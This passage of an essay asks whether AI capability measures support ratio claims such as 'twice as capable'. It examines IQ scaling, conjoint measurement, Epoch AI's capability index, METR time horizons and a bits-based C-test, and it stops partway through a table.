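Human intelligence tests have the same problem. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. This was a real ratio, but of ages rather than intelligence. It also made little sense for adults, whose performance doesn't keep rising with age.

Modern IQ tests compare people with others of the same age. Testers usually fit the results to a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Even the steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because testers assume a normal curve. A skewed curve could keep everyone's rank the same and make the second step twice as large as the first.

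Joel Michell, the realist about measurement, has argued since the 1990s that psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has neglected its most basic question, which is whether abilities come in amounts at all. Researchers assume that they do and then develop methods for estimating those amounts. Michell says the question is empirical and that researchers should test the assumption first. He also blames Stevens for defining measurement so broadly, as assigning numerals according to rules, that researchers don't have to ask whether there are any amounts to measure.

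In 2004 the psychologists Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied that a latent trait model already includes the hypothesis that the trait is a quantity, so researchers test that hypothesis, along with the model's other assumptions, whenever they check the fit. They are right that a poor fit would count against the model. But a good fit is weak evidence that the trait is a quantity if models that assume only an order fit at least as well, and they usually do because they are more flexible.

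### Conjoint measurement and the Rasch model

Michell's preferred test comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It uses the order of results that two factors produce together, such as a person's ability and a question's difficulty, and needs no operation like laying rods end to end.

Suppose Ann is as likely to answer a medium question correctly as Ben is to answer an easy one. Ann's lead over Ben in ability then exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. If Ben does as well on the medium question as Cal does on the easy one, Ben's lead over Cal equals Ann's lead over Ben. We can therefore use the difference in difficulty between the two questions as a unit of ability, and count how many of these units separate two people.

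This works only if the results meet certain conditions. The order of the people must be the same on every question, and the order of the questions must be the same for every person. A more demanding condition, double cancellation, involves three people and three questions. These invented success rates violate it:

| | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 80% | 60% |
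| Ben | 78% | 70% | 55% |
| Cal | 65% | 50% | 30% |

Ann does better on the medium question than Ben does on the easy one (80 percent against 78), so her lead over him in ability is larger than the gap in difficulty between those questions. Ben does better on the hard question than Cal does on the medium one (55 percent against 50), so his lead over Cal is larger than the gap between the medium and hard questions. Together, these leads imply that Ann should do better on the hard question than Cal does on the easy one, but she gets 60 percent and he gets 65. The ranking of the people is consistent, but no link function that applies to all three questions and uses only ability minus difficulty can produce these results.

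Luce and Tukey proved that if double cancellation and some further conditions hold, ability and difficulty both have interval scales with a common unit. The ability scale would still have no fixed zero, so "twice as able" would remain indeterminate. As with loudness, dividing ability by difficulty would fit the same results as well as subtracting difficulty from ability does.

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the Rasch model, which is item response theory with equal slopes, in 1960. Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer explained in 1979 that if the model is true, the probabilities of success meet all the conditions for conjoint measurement. The model also allows comparisons that don't depend on which questions people answer. If Ann has twice Ben's strength, then among questions that only one of them gets right, Ann is right twice as often as Ben. For example, if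 Ben has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly and Ann has a 94.7 percent chance, Ann alone succeeds 9.5 percent of the time and Ben alone 4.7 percent.

Michell objects that the Rasch model gets its intervals from randomness in people's answers. If everyone got every question below their ability right and every question above it wrong, we could use the answers to rank people and questions, but not to tell how far apart they are. He finds it paradoxical that removing error from a test should remove the evidence that ability is a quantity. A defender can reply that the randomness isn't all error, because how reliably someone succeeds may be part of their ability.

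Researchers have seldom tested the conditions on ability data, and their results are mixed. In 1993 Lazar Stankov and John Cregan had people complete series of letters, varying the load on memory and the time available. The conditions held, but the grids had only three rows and three columns, so few violations were possible. In 2011 Andrew Kyngdon tested reading data, which met the conditions only when he rearranged the questions in a way that conflicted with their supposed difficulty.

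Such tests are hard to interpret because, with 100 people contributing to each success rate, chance alone could produce a violation as large as the one in the table. AI systems may be better suited to these tests than people, because a researcher can give one system the same question thousands of times without earlier attempts affecting later ones.

The index's own curves, however, break one of the simple conditions, because the order of difficulty of the benchmarks depends on the system. On these curves, a system with a capability of 140 scores 25 percent on ARC-AGI and 39 percent on WeirdML, but a system at 150 scores 72 percent on ARC-AGI and 59 percent on WeirdML. A version of conjoint measurement with slope as a third factor could allow for this, but researchers would have to test a different set of conditions.

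### The acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI used the index to test whether AI progress had sped up. Of the 149 systems it analysed from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 set a new record. A line with one bend fitted these records better than a straight line. The best-fitting bend was at 8 April 2024, and the line rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year after. Progress on the index was 1.85 times as fast after the bend, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

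This ratio compares differences, so it needs only an interval scale, but it depends on measuring progress by differences in C. If we convert the two trend lines to strengths using WeirdML's slope, the gain in the year after the bend is about 5 times the gain in the year before. With ARC-AGI's slope, it is about 30 times. Shrinking every gap above the bend by a factor of 1.85 would keep all the systems in the same order but remove the acceleration. If the logistic model is right, the claim with a definite truth value is that the best system's log-odds of success on benchmarks rose 1.85 times as fast after the bend.

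The statistical evidence for a bend is fairly good but not overwhelming. Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, and the bent line did better than the straight one in 80 to 90 percent of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. Epoch didn't test a smooth curve, so the speed-up may have been gradual. Ho and colleagues had found a similar ratio of 1.95 with an earlier version of the method. On simulated data with no acceleration, that version wrongly detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

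The benchmarks also changed at about the same time as the systems. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out after 8 April 2024 and none in the four months before. Many of the new ones test mathematics, coding or multi-step tasks. Around that time, developers were starting to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are especially good at such tasks.

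A change in the mix of benchmarks could by itself produce a bend in a capability index. Suppose reasoning improves by 17 points every year and all other abilities by 4. An index that gives reasoning 30 percent of the weight rises by 7.9 points a year. If the weight on reasoning increases to 85 percent, the index rises by about 15 points a year, although neither reasoning nor the other abilities are improving any faster.

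The actual index has some protection because it has no explicit weights and fits all the benchmarks together. If the new benchmarks differed only in having steeper curves of the same shape, the fitted slopes would account for that. But a single capability number can't represent a change in which abilities the benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues found signs that these abilities vary separately: Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Refitting the index 100 times with random sets of benchmarks gave similar yearly growth, between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their scale in 95 percent of cases. However, the benchmarks for newer systems in a random set are still mostly newer ones, so this doesn't answer the objection.

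As a cross-check, Epoch AI looked at the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and found a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024. The speed-up also appears in an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but not in scores on WeirdML. The mathematics result could mean that progress really accelerated, or that the newer tests favoured reasoning models. WeirdML is only one benchmark, so its steadier trend doesn't rule out an acceleration. A better check would be to run systems from the whole period on one fixed set of questions, with the same balance of abilities at every level of difficulty. For now, the evidence is stronger for faster progress on benchmarks than for faster progress in capability generally.

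### Tying capability to training compute

One way to get a ratio from the index is to convert its points into a quantity that already has a zero. Ho and colleagues found that among systems built by the same recipe, capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, the number of calculations used in training. If F is the compute, then

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where b reflects the quality of the recipe. Their average estimate of k is 0.168. The best systems gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, which is as much as an unchanged recipe would gain from e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times the compute.

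"This system performs like one trained with 26 times the compute" is a ratio claim with a definite meaning, provided that the relationship holds over the whole range and we specify the training recipe. It doesn't require us to call the system 26 times as capable. The estimate of 26 is very uncertain, however. Across the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues studied, k ranged from 0.12, which would make the multiple about 98, to 0.20, which would make it about 16.

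An index meant to measure a latent trait can also partly reflect compute and model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that standard latent trait methods often extract a dominant factor that is mainly a proxy for parameter count. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence several capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores, and allows for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than ordinary factor models after adjusting for complexity. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

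These results are a reason to prefer Kearns's capabilities to a single factor that mostly tracks size. They don't make "twice as capable" determinate, because someone still has to choose a latent factor's zero and unit. Using several capabilities also brings back the problem of how to weight them.

### Rating what each question demands

Adding new systems or benchmarks to a jointly fitted index can change the scores of old systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating the questions directly. It describes levels from 0 to 5 and above for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural sciences. GPT-4o then used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

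A system's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, counting only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and an average score of 62 percent on the relevant questions. Repeating the hardest of these questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40 percent but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. Measuring ability this way removes much of the dependence on the mix of questions that makes ratios of benchmark scores hard to interpret.

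Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, call these ratio scales and try to calibrate them against the world's population. If a share p of people can answer a question, its level is

level = −log_B(p),

where B is the factor by which the share falls at each level. With B = 10, a question that 1 person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that 1 in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. Zero means that everyone succeeds, and changing B changes only the unit, so level 4 is determinately twice level 2. But the doubled quantity is the logarithm of rarity. The second question is 100 times as rare an achievement as the first, and nothing in the data favours the logarithm as the measure of ability. An earlier rule of thumb for the same scales added half a level to each question, which makes the levels 2.5 and 4.5, a ratio of 1.8.

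No single value of B fits the original levels either. Romero and colleagues estimated B at about 32 for volume (how much work a question involves), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Going up two levels would therefore divide the share of people who succeed by about 1,000 for volume and 26 for knowledge, and would hardly change it for comprehension. These estimates are rough because language models extrapolated the world population's success rates from limited samples. In trials where the researchers knew the true success rates, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests but 12 to 16 points on an international school test.

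The volume scale shows most clearly why a level of 4 needn't mean twice as much as a level of 2. Zhou and colleagues define volume as proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. If one task takes 10 minutes and another takes 100, the base-10 logarithms of their times in minutes are 1 and 2, so the second is twice the first. In seconds, the logarithms are 2.78 and 3.78, so the second is only 1.36 times the first. The second task takes 10 times as long in either unit.

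## Task length as a measure of capability

Unlike latent traits, time has a true zero and a familiar unit. METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by how long people need for the tasks that the systems can complete, and calls the result a time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 has about four times GPT-5's time horizon. To conclude that it is four times as capable, we would also have to assume that capability is proportional to time horizon.

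### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times people on the tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI systems and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person 30 minutes and another 120 counts as a 60-minute task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's value instead.

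Next, an AI system attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results, assuming that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. We can write this as

odds of success = (h / t)^k,

where t is the time people need, h is the system's horizon, and k is how sharply its success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the odds are 4 to 1, which is h divided by 4^(1/k). The formula is the same as the one relating strength to difficulty in a capability index, except that minutes now supply the unit for both.

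The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long a system works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

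### What "twice the horizon" depends on

"A has twice B's time horizon" is either true or false once we fix the success rate, the tasks and the people whose completion times we use to measure task length. Changing any of these can change the ratio.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's early figures for GPT-5 and o3 at two success levels. These are enough to determine both curves, so we can calculate the horizons at other levels.

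| Success level | GPT-5 | o3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (calculated) | 12.5 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.77 |
| 50% (METR) | 137 minutes | 92 minutes | 1.49 |
| 80% (METR) | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | 1.25 |
| 95% (calculated) | 3.7 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.03 |
| 99% (calculated) | 29 seconds | 35 seconds | 0.83 |

GPT-5's lead shrinks as the required success rate rises, and at 99 percent o3 has the longer horizon. The last row is an extrapolation and is weak evidence about the systems themselves. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. But the arithmetic shows that when two systems have different values of k, the ratio between their horizons changes with the success rate, and their order can change too.

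If every system had the same k, the ratio would be the same at every level. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of METR's model with this restriction. It predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's original did, by 11 of 12 measures. So some of the difference between 1.49 and 1.25 may be noise in the estimated slopes.

The choice of tasks can greatly change the ratio between two systems' time horizons. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent. The ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's fell by 28 percent, and the ratio of GPT-5's to that of the GPT-4 version with the larger fall more than tripled, although none of the systems had changed. METR expects horizons outside software to range over several orders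 of magnitude.

The ratio between two systems' horizons can also depend on whose times are used. If METR had hired people who were twice as fast on every task, all the horizons would halve and their ratios would stay the same. But METR says that its contractors know less about each task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs, and this lack of context could slow them by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose that people with full context would need t^0.8 minutes for a task that takes METR's contractors t minutes. A 10-minute task would then take about 6 minutes, and a 1,000-minute task about 250. The ratio between two systems with horizons of 293 and 719 minutes would fall from 2.45 to 2.05.

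Measurement error is a separate problem, and it has grown as systems have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Even if the estimate of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 were exact, the newer system's horizon could be anywhere from 1.1 to 13 times as long. The task set has few very long tasks, and their human completion times are more often guesses. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Adding longer tasks would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't establish whether capability is proportional to minutes.

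### Minutes or doublings

Lee lists METR's estimates for five well-known systems. We can measure each gain in minutes or count how many times the horizon doubled.

| System | Horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 540 | 2.0 |

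The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 adds the most minutes of the four steps but the fewest doublings. Both columns are calculated from the same horizons, so which step was the biggest advance in capability depends on whether capability rises in proportion to the horizon or to its logarithm.

One argument for the logarithm starts from how long people take. A practised solver may finish a crossword in 5 minutes when a beginner needs 50, but few of us would call the first person ten times as intelligent, or even ten times as good at crosswords. Times also rise steeply as problems get harder. If each step in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, and each step in ability halves it, then

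time = c × 2^(difficulty − ability),

where c is a constant. A system whose horizon doubles has then moved up one step in difficulty, and exponential growth in the horizon is steady growth in ability.

Psychologists often find that the logarithms of people's response times roughly follow a normal curve. But in the lognormal model that Wim van der Linden published in 2006, a person's times depend on their speed, which is separate from their ability, so a slow, careful person can be very able. The exponential formula also doesn't require measuring ability by the logarithm. As with a capability index, we could rescale difficulty and ability and divide one by the other instead of subtracting, and the predicted times would be the same. On that scale, someone who takes half as long on every task has twice the ability.

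A second argument against the linear reading is that it can make a single upgrade a bigger advance than the whole earlier history of AI. METR's 50 percent estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, released two and a half months apart, are 293 and 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, the upgrade added 426 units, more than the 293 that separate Opus 4.5 from a system that can't do anything. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough that the actual gain may have been much smaller, but the same result follows for any system with more than twice its predecessor's horizon.

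If one thing has twice as much of something as another, the difference between them equals the smaller amount. An adult who is twice as tall as a child is taller by the child's full height. Likewise, calling Opus 4.6 twice as capable as Opus 4.5 implies that the upgrade added as much capability as Opus 4.5 had in total. Many people who would call it twice as capable would probably reject that implication, which suggests that they use "twice" to mean "much more". Their reaction counts against equating capability with task length in minutes, but it doesn't establish that the logarithm of task length is the right measure, since a square root would also shrink the latest gains.

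Nguyen and Fithian provide better evidence about the logarithm. They estimated each system's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. They then stretched and shifted the abilities to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996). So the logarithm of METR's published horizon is very nearly a measure of log-odds of success on these tasks. It therefore has the same meaning as a capability index and depends on the assumed curve in the same way.

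For individual tasks, the relationship between time and difficulty is less regular. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs roughly in line with the logarithm of time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and doublings aren't equal steps either, at least in that range. Nobody knows whether this logarithmic pattern holds for tasks that take people weeks.

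If the logarithm of task length tracks ability, "twice as capable" becomes harder to defend, because the logarithm of a time has no natural zero. Switching from minutes to seconds would change the ratio between two models' logarithms, as with the volume scale for test questions. Opus 4.6 is two doublings ahead of GPT-5 in either unit, but that difference can't be converted into a multiple of ability.

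The fact that durations add doesn't give capability a ratio scale. Doing two one-hour tasks in a row takes a person two hours, just as two rods laid end to end have the length of both. But METR doesn't count the pair as a two-hour task. It describes 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work could be split among many people. A long task in METR's sense, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new fault, has parts that depend on one another. METR therefore deliberately excludes doing separate tasks in sequence, the operation that makes durations add, from its measure of difficulty.

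### What longer tasks are worth

A defender of measuring capability in minutes can reply that capability matters because of what it lets people do, and that people value time. Employers pay by the hour. A system that can take over a day's work is more useful than one that can take over an hour's, and it seems fair to call it eight times as useful. If "capable" means economically useful, a linear scale of minutes could be the right one, and our intuitions about version numbers could be wrong.

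To check this, suppose k is 1, slightly above the values of 0.8 and 0.9 that METR's figures imply for GPT-5 and o3. A system with horizon h then completes a task of length t with probability h / (h + t). We can compare horizons of 2 and 4 hours on 100 hours of work, counting an hour as done if the system completes the task it belongs to.

| Work to be done | Horizon of 2 hours | Horizon of 4 hours | Ratio |
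|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of half-hour tasks | 80 hours done | 89 hours done | 1.11 |
| 60 hours of half-hour tasks, 40 of eight-hour tasks | 56 | 67 | 1.19 |
| 100 hours of eight-hour tasks | 20 | 33 | 1.67 |

Doubling the horizon never doubles the work done. The ratio of the two systems' output approaches 2 only for tasks so long that both nearly always fail. An employer might still value the longer horizon at more than twice as much, for instance if it removed the need for a supervisor. But that value would depend on the employer's costs and differ from one business to another.

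METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's eight-hour day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks from its own research. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79 percent at monitoring training runs to 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

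On the shorter of these tasks, "twice as successful" is determinately true of OpenAI's estimates. If k is 1, the same change corresponds to a horizon 2.9 times as long, and the change on the longer tasks corresponds to a horizon 3.6 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on these data, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one at 80 percent success. That figure depends on the extrapolation, but a gap close to that size means an employer can't convert METR's minutes into hours of useful work without data from the specific job.

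Because the horizon is measured in time, "twice the horizon" has a definite meaning. The horizon can also help someone who knows their mix of tasks predict how much work a system will complete. But a system with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful, even if usefulness is measured in hours.

### Exponential growth and straight lines

Calling growth exponential means making a series of ratio claims, because exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period of equal length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. According to METR, an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Nguyen and Fithian add that the method estimates horizons without using release dates,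 so it doesn't build in the trend.

Taking logarithms turns the exponential curve into a straight line. If H is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time, the horizon after time T is H × 2^(T/d), and its base-2 logarithm is log₂(H) + T/d, which rises by the same amount every month. The same progress therefore looks accelerating on a plot of the horizon and steady on a plot of its logarithm. The claim that the horizon in minutes is growing exponentially is definitely true or false, but the claim that capability is growing exponentially is indeterminate if both scales are admissible for capability.

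Some changes of scale preserve exponential growth but alter its speed. The square root of a quantity that doubles every seven months also grows exponentially, but it doubles every 14 months. Describing growth as exponential therefore requires only a scale on which equal ratios stay equal, such as Stevens's logarithmic interval scale, while saying that it doubles every seven months requires a ratio scale.

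Claims of acceleration have a similar weakness. On the dates Lee gives, the doublings from GPT-4 to o1 took about six months each, those from o1 to GPT-5 just under four, and those from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 about three. The logarithm of the horizon therefore bends upwards, as Epoch AI's index does in 2024. This is an acceleration in minutes of task length, not necessarily in capability, and the estimate for the last system has a wide interval. The trend also depends on the tasks chosen. Before a correction in March, METR's change of task set in January 2026 had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which raised the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold.

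If 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones, the horizon of a system improving at a constant rate would grow quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then more slowly. Anyone who saw only the horizons might report a sudden advance followed by a slowdown, even though the rate of improvement measured in log-odds had not changed.

### Whether intelligence can grow in proportion

Philosophers have argued about exponential growth in intelligence itself. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers considers a machine that is more intelligent than its designers and can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. He calls the difference in intelligence between the first such machine and its designers δ, and supposes that each new machine exceeds the last by at least δ. Repeating this step eventually leads to superintelligence, unless something interferes.

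A fixed difference δ requires an interval scale. Chalmers also compares gaps when he suggests that a superintelligence would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If the mouse scores 1 and the human 100, the threshold for superintelligence is 199 if the gaps are measured as differences and 10,000 if they are measured as ratios.

Chalmers also discusses what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how it might fail, in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence produces only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at about 1.21 times the starting point.

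These percentages have definite values only on a ratio scale. Suppose that four generations of machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800, so that each doubles the last. If we instead give the first generation 10 and add one point for each doubling, the scores are 10, 11, 12 and 13. The gains are now 10, 9.1 and 8.3 percent, which look like diminishing returns. We could also rescore the generations in Chalmers's example of failure as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, because each is better than the last, and a ranking contains no other information. If intelligence can only be ranked, the proportionality thesis and its denial are therefore both indeterminate.

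Chalmers recognises that his argument assumes a measure of intelligence. Later in the paper, he replaces intelligence with any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that increases in it bring proportionate or greater increases in the ability to create systems that have it. One could choose a capacity with a unit, such as the time horizon on AI research tasks. It would then be a factual question whether doubling a system's horizon also doubles the horizon of the successors it produces. But a capacity chosen for its convenient unit may be only weakly related to the abilities people care about, so it could grow explosively while those abilities grow modestly.

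David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the growth Chalmers describes is implausible, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects a few slow stages to hold up research even if AI speeds up the rest, and physical limits to eventually slow hardware improvement.

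The evidence from chips doesn't depend on how intelligence is scaled, because researchers and transistors can be counted. This evidence makes it less likely that self-improving systems could keep doubling at a constant rate without ever-increasing effort. A defender of Chalmers can answer that more capable machines would supply the extra effort. Whether they would supply enough is an empirical question about research output.

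Another of Thorstad's reasons depends more on the choice of scale. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. But chess programs' performance is usually measured in Elo points, and a linear gain in Elo points is an exponential gain in strength. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 points, ten doublings multiply computing power by about 1,000 and add 600 points, which multiplies strength by about 32. Strength still grows more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad's argument requires, but it grows exponentially over time. If each doubling added 120 points, strength would grow in proportion to computing power, and Elo ratings would still rise linearly.

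Thorstad describes his target as the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. That is a claim about ratios, so without a ratio scale of intelligence, neither he nor its supporters can show whether it is true. Much of the dispute doesn't depend on such a scale. Once we agree on what counts as a new generation of machines, there is a definite answer to whether each generation takes less time and computing power to design than the last. There is also a definite answer to whether the sequence will ever reach a machine that can run a chip factory without human help. If the sequence levels off below that point, it does so on every scale that ranks the machines in the same order.

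## Test difficulty measured in bits

METR's time horizon has a unit, but nobody has shown that capability is proportional to it. A theory of heat engines made ratios of temperature meaningful, and a theory of computation might do the same for difficulty. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) introduces C-test ONE, which rates the difficulty of each question in bits before any person or leading model has solved it. A model's ability is also measured in bits, on what he describes as a ratio scale with an absolute zero. If he is right, "twice as able" has a definite meaning, and nobody has to choose a zero, as Epoch AI did for its index.

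### The cost of finding a rule

The questions ask for the next terms of a sequence. It is easy to check whether a proposed rule fits the terms shown, but hard to find the rule, because there are so many candidates. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a general method, universal search, which tries all possible programs with more and more running time until one gives the answer. If that program is ℓ bits long and runs for t steps, the search takes at most about 2^ℓ × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is ℓ + log₂(t). Levin complexity is the smallest value of that sum among all the programs that give the answer:

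Levin complexity = minimum of [ℓ + log₂(t)].

Say one program is 10 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, while another is 14 bits long and takes 16 steps. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps gives 20 and 18, so the complexity is 18 if no other program has a lower sum. An extra bit of length raises the sum as much as doubling the running time does.

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built the first C-test on this idea in 1998, using letter series. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that people did worse on more complex series, and that their results correlated with their IQ test scores. But the programs were in a minimal computer language that contained no knowledge of the world. It would treat the names of the months as just a long string of letters, so a series based on them would count as very difficult even though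 a child could continue it.

### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE replaces the minimal language with English, and the computer with a small language model, called the reference machine. A program is now a phrase such as "Month names reversed". Its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to the phrase, given the sequence. Each word adds to the length, and a word with a probability of 1/8 adds 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. Running time is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generates while working out the answer.

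One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Each term is a month's name spelled backwards, cut to three letters and numbered. The main reference machine, Qwen3-14B, received these five terms with various descriptions and had to produce the next 20.

| Description | Cost in bits | Tokens used | Correct terms | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | failed |
| "nth month" | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 | failed |
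| "Month names reversed" | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 | 50.3 |
| "English month names reversed" | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 | 55.5 |

The item's difficulty is therefore 50.3 bits, of which 10.8 come from the running time. This is an upper limit, since the pipeline assigned 38.0 bits to "Months reversed" but never ran it. Two other reference machines needed the whole rule spelled out, so the same item's difficulty was 114 bits for Qwen3-8B and 128 bits for Phi-4-reasoning.

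### What the twelve models scored

Another language model wrote 151 items, and a series of checks removed most of them. One check rejects a sequence if a rival rule of similar complexity continues it differently. For example, a, b, b, c, c could continue with c (the nth letter appears n times) or with d (every letter after a appears twice). Another check requires the reference machine to continue the sequence correctly from some description. With Qwen3-14B, 51 items remained.

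Twelve models, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol, each tried every item three times and had to get the next five terms right. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the models' average success was −0.79. Success fell from 82 percent on items below 50 bits to 10 percent on items above 190 bits. Hernández-Orallo estimates a model's ability as the difficulty at which a logistic curve fitted to its successes falls to 50 percent. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch index, the rank correlation between these estimates and the index scores was +0.76.

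Both figures are evidence that the bits put items and models in roughly the right order. They can't support a ratio scale, because squaring every number would leave a rank correlation unchanged. They also give little support to Levin's formula. Leaving out the running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78, and counting the letters in the original rule gives −0.68. Using a model to assign bits to phrases does seem to help, though. With Phi-4-reasoning as the reference machine, the correlation was −0.72 for the bits and only −0.36 for the letter count.

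### Whether different machines agree on the ratios

The best evidence for a ratio scale comes from comparing the three reference machines. If they all measure ability from the same zero, one machine's numbers should be a fixed multiple of another's, as with the kelvin and Rankine scales, which both start at absolute zero but use Celsius-sized and Fahrenheit-sized degrees. If their zeros differ, the numbers will also differ by an offset, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do. An offset would change the ratios. For example, adding 40 bits to abilities of 80 and 40 bits changes their ratio from 2 to 1.5.

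Hernández-Orallo fitted a line to the twelve models' abilities for each pair of machines. The offsets were +7, +1 and −3 bits, all statistically compatible with zero. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, while Phi-4-reasoning gave about the same values as Qwen3-14B. The data therefore fit a shared zero, but the test is weak because two of the twelve models fail nearly everything and land near zero under every machine, which pulls the lines towards the origin. Without those two models, the offsets are still compatible with zero but less certain.

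Individual ratios also vary more than the fitted lines suggest. We can recover each ability from the points where the published curves cross two thirds and one third.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
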